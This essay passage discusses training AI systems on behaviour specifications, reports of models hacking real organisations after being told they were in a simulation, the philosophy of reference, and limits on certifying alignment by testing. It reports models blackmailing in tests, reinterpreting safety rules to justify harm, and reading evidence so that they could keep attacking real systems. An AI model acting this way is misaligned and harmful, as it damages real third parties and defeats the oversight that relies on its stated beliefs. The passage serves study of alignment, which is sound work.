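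Publishing the text doesn't make a network follow it either. According to Constantin, OpenAI admits that its systems "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Developers have to train on it, and there is some evidence about how well this training carries over to new cases. In Li and colleagues' experiments, two language models misbehaved in 68% and 54% of tests like the blackmail scenarios. After training on documents about a specification and then on simple conversations that followed it, they misbehaved in 5% and 7%. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone reduced misbehavior nearly as much. However, one of the models did about as well without the documents when it was trained on enough conversations that included step-by-step reasoning.

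Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing a specification. They started with five bare rules, then added either the reasons for each rule or a longer list of detailed rules. Both additions helped. With only the bare rules, the systems sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify the harm it was meant to prevent. One system did this in 20% of cases, compared with 12% when it had the detailed rules and 2% when it had the reasons.

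At Anthropic, training a model on documents about the company's specification, together with stories about AI systems that behave well, cut its blackmail rate in tests from 65% to 19%. This is encouraging because the documents and stories looked nothing like the tests, but 19% is still high.

Mowshowitz complains that in many of the examples in OpenAI's new text, every consideration supports the same answer, so readers cannot learn from them what to do when considerations conflict. The cheese experiment illustrates the problem, because a reader cannot tell which rule is meant from an example that fits every candidate rule.

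### Told that it was a simulation

An AI system can also understand an instruction and still do harm because the instruction contains a false claim about the world. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases. In tests of hacking ability, Anthropic's AI systems had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. They were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake gave them access, and they broke into real organisations' computers.

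A better formal language would not have helped, because the statement "You have no internet access" was clear enough but false. The route finder with a wrong map fails in the same way.

Anthropic first attributed the incidents to the systems misunderstanding their surroundings. In September it withdrew part of that explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on the systems' stated beliefs. It now finds that the systems interpreted evidence in ways that allowed them to continue, and that they pursued the task recklessly.

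The original explanation best fits an unreleased research system that spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real. It concluded, against most of the evidence, that it was looking at a complete copy. It stopped at once when it later recognised the mistake, but when Anthropic's researchers reran it from points in the record, it usually carried on.

That explanation fits Claude Mythos 5 much less well. It kept stating that it was in a simulation. The researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, then reran the system from there. It acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. Only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Fresh copies that saw the same outputs without the history were also much more likely to judge them real.

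Under OpenAI's new Spec, a system should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task is described as a simulation or looks like one. This rule has the advantage of not depending on the system to judge its surroundings correctly. Mowshowitz wonders why it mentions only side effects, since the direct effects of an action are just as real.

### Whether a language model's words refer

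In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly described its target as a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as a fictional one. The system's commands reached the real company, although the name in the exercise referred to the fictional one.

Some people doubt that the system used the name to refer to anything, because a language model trained only on text has had contact with words but never with the things they stand for. The permutation argument seems to support them, since swapping Ada and Rex throughout the interpretation would leave every sentence in the training text unchanged. On this view, people who read the output supply the reference themselves. Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill, and denied that the trail depicts anyone.

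However, people often refer to things they have never encountered. Putnam also said that he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms because other speakers of his language can tell the two trees apart. A language model learns its words from text by those same speakers, who wrote what they did partly because of actual elms, whereas the ant's trail has no connection with Churchill.

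A skeptic can object that a person who borrows a word intends to use it as others do. A parrot also gets its words from people, but few would say that it refers to anything. The dispute is therefore about whether a network has such intentions, or whether belonging to the chain of speakers is enough without them. The second position seems more plausible for a system that uses a word much as competent speakers do, corrects itself when they object, and acts on the result. An agent that sends commands to a particular computer also has causal contact with that computer.

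Even so, contact does not guarantee that a word refers to what its author meant, as the example of the company with the unlucky name shows. That company lost records whether or not the system's words referred to it.

### What finite tests can certify

Learned systems do resemble first-order theories in one respect, which is that a finite number of constraints usually doesn't determine a single system. Unless a finite set of examples or tests covers every possible input, it fits networks that behave differently from each other on the remaining inputs. Several writers have argued from this that nobody can certify an AI system as aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people intend.

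Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no polynomial-time procedure can certify every aligned system without ever certifying a misaligned one. One theorem rests on the fact that, for a common type of network, checking even simple properties of its outputs is NP-complete. For AI systems that can carry out any computation, Rice's theorem makes the problem undecidable, but Agarwal notes that this result does not cover language models in actual use, because their memory and precision are limited.

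Agarwal's other theorem is about evidence and, like the one in *The Alignment Trap*, relies on inputs that nobody has tested. Agarwal's example is a system that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. An aligned system with a threshold of 0.04 and a misaligned one with a threshold of 0.06 give the same outputs except on inputs between those two values, so tests on other inputs cannot distinguish them.

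The example is weaker than it looks. A tester who knows the standard can try x = 0.05, where the two outputs differ. That single test gives the right verdict for every threshold except 0.05. Agarwal defines a verifier as something that receives the whole system, so it could read θ directly, but the proof relies on the unstated assumption that it receives only outputs.

The objection has less force for a large network, because nobody can yet read from billions of weights how a language model will behave in every situation. In practice, testers are mostly in the position that the theorem describes. Better methods might change this, whereas no advance in method will let PA prove its own consistency. The NP-completeness result is about the hardest cases, but developers need to verify one particular network, and they could choose a design that makes this easier.

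It may also be reasonable to accept a verifier that rejects some aligned systems. Such rejections are a nuisance, like the agent leaving a safe pump switched off. Agarwal agrees that existing tools can quickly and correctly certify properties of a network over a limited range of inputs.

Tests can also support a claim weaker than certainty. Suppose testers draw 3,000 cases at random from the situations in which people will use a system, and it fails in none of them. If its failure rate were one in 1,000, the chance of it passing every test would be only about 5%. That would be good evidence for many products, but a system that handles a billion requests a day would still fail a million times daily at that rate.

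The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble actual use, and Anthropic's incidents show how easily that assumption fails. Before the incidents, the company had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within its limits. In the one it has since built, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer systems did so in about 30%. The newer systems did harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This was true in the new test, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for a system in real surroundings.
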